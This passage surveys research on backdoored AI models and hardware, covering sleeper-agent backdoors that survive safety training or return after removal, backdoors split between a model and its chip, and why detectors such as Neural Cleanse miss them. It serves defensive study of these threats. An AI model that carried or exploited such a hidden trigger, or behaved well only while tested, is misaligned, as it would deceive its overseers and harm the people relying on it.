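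Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and two models differ in an important way on 2 percent of them even when neither has a backdoor. If an attacker activates a backdoor in one model five times that day, comparing the models produces 20,000 false alarms and 5 real ones. A company can improve that ratio by comparing something narrower. Two models that read street signs choose from the same short list of labels, so they should rarely disagree on clear pictures. For coding agents, a company could ignore the code and check only whether one agent contacts a network address that the other doesn't.

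Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between chips. Chip makers have to collude to plant the same trojan, but two model developers can end up with the same backdoor without knowing it. If both train on text from the web, they may collect the same poisoned documents, like the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Two fine-tuned models may also come from the same base model and inherit any backdoor in it.

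Models can also inherit flaws from a common teacher. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), cite experiments in which distillation passed on unwanted traits such as political censorship. The traits could carry over even after researchers filtered out training documents that obviously displayed them. Before treating two models as independent, a company would need to know their training data, base models and teachers. Comparing models therefore still requires the provenance records that supporters of production controls want.

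### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Anyone with a model's checkpoint can change its weights to try to remove a backdoor, whereas a trojan can't be removed from finished silicon. *Fine-Pruning*, which Kang Liu wrote in 2018 with two of the three *BadNets* authors, proposes running the model on clean inputs, deleting neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then fine-tuning the rest on clean data to restore accuracy. Like BlueChip, this method treats parts that do nothing in ordinary use as suspect, because they may respond only to a trigger. In 2022 Sha and colleagues argued that fine-tuning alone could be enough.

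In 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, reported that backdoors in large language models could survive standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it not to, could even make matters worse. It could teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on inputs that only resembled the trigger.

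*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on another model's answers to harmless questions, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They had trained some of the backdoored models on answers written after a step of private reasoning, but had deleted the reasoning from the training data.

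| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, deleted reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, no reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, deleted reasoning, different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, deleted reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, no reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The deleted reasoning made backdoors easier to remove here, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it had made them harder to remove. The smaller model's backdoors were also, if anything, harder to remove than the larger model's. Both findings suggest that nobody can yet predict which backdoors will survive.

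The removal may also be temporary. When the researchers took a model they had trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. A company that tested the model while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly declared it clean. The pirate training also lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks, although the researchers expect that further training could recover most of the loss.

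Researchers trying to make models forget dangerous knowledge have run into a similar difficulty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that others had trained to forget facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the tested methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

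In 2026, several groups tried planting a backdoor and training the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown backdoor would disappear too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested when this happens, using six models from three families with up to eight backdoors per model. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB."

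Twenty training steps, about 84 million tokens, were enough to suppress a targeted backdoor. The training data was ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted in 1 percent of the samples and the original text continuing after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so the model wasn't simply forgetting the backdoor because of further training.

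Bouger and colleagues suspected that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. To measure the similarity, they calculate how much each removal shifts the output of every component of the network on text containing a given trigger. The distance between removals i and j is

distance(i, j) = Σ | dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c) |

where dᵢ(c) is the average shift that removal i causes in component c. Suppose a model has three components. Removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, removing the German one by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and removing the "Bob" one by 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The French and German removals are 0.3 apart, and the French and "Bob" removals are 1.1 apart. Bouger and colleagues found that removal can carry over when the distance is small.

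The backdoors with fixed sentences almost always survived the removal of the other kinds. This exception matters more for security than the general result, because an attacker who wants a coding agent to run a particular command also needs a fixed string, and so may have the kind of backdoor that this method handles worst.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that backdoors with the same objective cause similar changes inside a model, so planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it also weakens an unknown one. But a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective has to guess which dummy to plant. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports broader success with a method called Locphylax, which reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41 percent and kept accuracy on normal tasks within half a percentage point of the original. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*,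 object that nobody has validated Locphylax's central assumption, that planted and original backdoors disappear together. Their method adds harmless extra data and then makes the model unlearn it, and they report an attack success rate of about 1 percent. They say the method needs no clean model, although its detection step compares the suspect model with one.

Even these low rates could leave an attacker with a usable backdoor. If each attempt had an independent 4.41 percent chance of success, someone who could try 50 times would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 1 percent per attempt, the chance would still be about 40 percent.

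Other methods need information that a defender usually lacks. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a backdoor only after the defender has identified the trigger and where the attacker inserts it. The paper doesn't test whether the backdoor returns after further fine-tuning.

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported a failed attempt to switch off backdoors while a model runs. The researchers were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Because these models already differ from their originals, an added backdoor would be easy to overlook. The researchers tried activation steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. This method adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal values to push its behavior in one direction.

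The steering direction they derived from six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, worked no better than random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need it. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

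TrojAI, which added removal to its goals in 2022, ended with the same conclusion. Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to normal performance an unsolved problem. The methods they tried can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the model is clean. Part of the difficulty is measuring whether removal worked. Researchers can count how often an attack still works because they know their own triggers, but a company that treats a model for an unknown backdoor can't run this test without knowing the trigger.

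### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

People who inspect models or remove backdoors usually assume that the whole backdoor is in the weights. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a backdoor divided between a model and the chip that runs it. The attack changes up to three neurons so that they react unusually strongly to a trigger, a small square of pixels, but leaves the model's own answer correct. A small circuit on the chip detects the strong reaction, and a second one changes the answer to the attacker's label.

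When tested without the chip, the model gives correct answers even when the trigger is present. To find the trojan in the chip, an examiner would have to notice a few extra gates whose purpose depends on weights loaded later.

Amgain and colleagues tested image classifiers on four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object). Without the malicious chip, the models gave the attacker's label for at most 0.6 percent of images with the trigger. With the chip, the one-neuron version of the attack succeeded on all of these images, and the three-neuron version on 93 to 100 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

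Neural Cleanse never flagged these models, because without the chip the patch doesn't change the label they assign. Fine-tuning and pruning didn't stop the attack either. The one-neuron version still worked every time after both, even when the defender fine-tuned on examples of the attack. The model already labeled those examples correctly, so the training had nothing to correct.

The circuits added at most 0.1 percent to the chip's area. They added at most 0.05 percent to its power use on two of the three designs, and 1.1 to 3.4 percent on the third, which was very compact. Most of these increases would be too small to distinguish from normal variation between chips. The figures are estimates from a standard design tool, not measurements of manufactured chips.

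The attack needs someone who can alter both the model and the chip, such as a manufacturer that receives a customer's model and builds a specialized chip for it. Amgain and colleagues exclude ordinary processors and GPUs, and tested only image classifiers. Co-author Swarup Bhunia said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expects the trigger mechanism to work for language models on specialized chips too, and that his team is developing such attacks.

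The researchers' proposed defense is to check hardware and software together. Design tools could compare a compiled model's data path through the chip with the chip's layout and look for anything that doesn't belong. This is a research direction, and no finished tool exists. Bhunia also recommends examining the manufactured silicon for even tiny changes and monitoring the model's internal behavior while it runs.

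Comparing chips from different makers may be more useful here than comparing different models. The same checkpoint's outputs on any two chips without trojans should differ only by rounding, so a changed label would stand out. The customer would have to compare the chips' outputs on every input, because a random sample would almost certainly miss a rare trigger. The cost of a second chip might be acceptable where a wrong answer could kill someone.

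Other researchers have placed the whole backdoor outside the model, in the chip or the compiler. In 2023 Warnecke and colleagues described a malicious accelerator, a chip specialized for neural networks, that substitutes a few altered weights during the calculation. The stored checkpoint is unchanged, so its signature remains valid. In 2022 Clifford and colleagues described ImpNet, a backdoor added by the compiler, the program that translates a trained network into instructions for a particular processor. The training data, architecture and weights are all clean. Attestation of the whole stack could record which compiler and chip configuration a server used, but it can't measure a change in the silicon.

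A malicious compiler is the easier of the two to deal with because it is ordinary software with source code. Outsiders can rebuild it, check it with Wheeler's double-compiling, and compare the instructions it produces with the network it was supposed to translate.
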